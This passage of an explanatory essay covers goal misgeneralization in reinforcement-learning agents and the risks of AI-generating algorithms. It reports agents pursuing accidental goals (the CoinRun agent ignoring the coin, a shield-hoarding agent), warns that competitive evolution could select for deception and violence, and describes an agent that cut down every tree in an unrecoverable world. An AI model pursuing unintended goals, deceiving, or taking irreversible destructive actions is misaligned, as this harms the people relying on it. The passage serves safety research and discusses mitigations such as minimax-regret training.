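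He also thought researchers would have less control over the resulting system's values. If they copied nature by making agents compete to survive, they might select for violence and deception because these help an agent win. They could do this by accident, or knowingly if it seemed faster. This differs from the problem in CoinRun because the agents might learn exactly what the competition rewards.

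Another of his concerns is that an AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box, whereas people who build a machine piece by piece should understand more of it. He concedes that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter. He also asks whether it would be ethical to repeat evolution if the simulated animals could suffer.

Clune gives three reasons for publishing anyway. He believes technology does more good than harm, though he admits this technology could be an exception. He thinks society can prepare better if it knows about the risks. He also finds it hard to imagine people not taking this route if it is the fastest. The last two are good reasons to warn people, but weaker reasons to call for more investment in AI-GAs, as his paper also does. Even if someone will eventually build such a system, building it later would leave more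 time for the safety research he calls essential.

### How well the replies hold up

A search can produce learning rules that people can read, such as the DQNReg loss and Discovered Policy Optimisation. This partly answers the worry about opacity, because readable rules make it easier to check how an agent learns. But they may not show what goal the agent will pursue. PPO is a readable, human-written rule, yet the CoinRun agent trained with it still ignored the coin. That agent's accidental goal came from the training levels and the network, so reading the rule wouldn't have revealed it.

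Another reply is that the optimisers found inside networks so far look narrow. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers trained on simple regression problems can carry out something close to gradient descent on the examples in their input. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network trained by ordinary RL on Sokoban forms internal plans for pushing boxes, and that altering those plans changes what it does. Neither system appears to have any objective beyond its small task. This evidence comes from small networks on problems where researchers knew roughly what to look for, so it tells us little about what a much larger network might contain.

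The best-supported reply is that more varied tasks can remove accidental goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues corrected the agent that hoarded shields by training it on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25. In both cases, though, the researchers knew what to vary. Training on 100,000 different CoinRun levels hadn't helped while the coin stayed in the same place.

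A task generator might find the right variation by itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If finding the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score may therefore never correct it. A generator that looks for the mazes with the highest regret, meaning the best possible score minus the mouse's score, would instead keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1.

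Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that comes within a small margin of the best possible result against such a generator will also be within that margin on any mixture of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods prevented accidental goals better than training on random mazes did, but still sometimes failed. The proof assumes that the generator can produce the revealing cases and that the reward is correct in them. Every generator keeps some things fixed, and an agent can still learn an accidental goal based on them.

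By the reasoning of Hubinger and colleagues, varied tasks also have a drawback, since they make training more likely to produce an optimiser. Widening the task distribution could therefore make learned optimisers more common while bringing their objectives closer to the reward. No experiment has yet measured both effects together.

The agents Sutton proposes, which never stop learning, could in principle correct an accidental goal after it causes trouble. Shah and colleagues tested such an agent in a small world where it earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. Once the agent became good at cutting, it cleared nearly all of them and went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave enough trees standing for the forest to regrow. When the researchers changed the world so that a cleared forest could never grow back, the agent still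 cut down every tree and then had no way to learn to do better.
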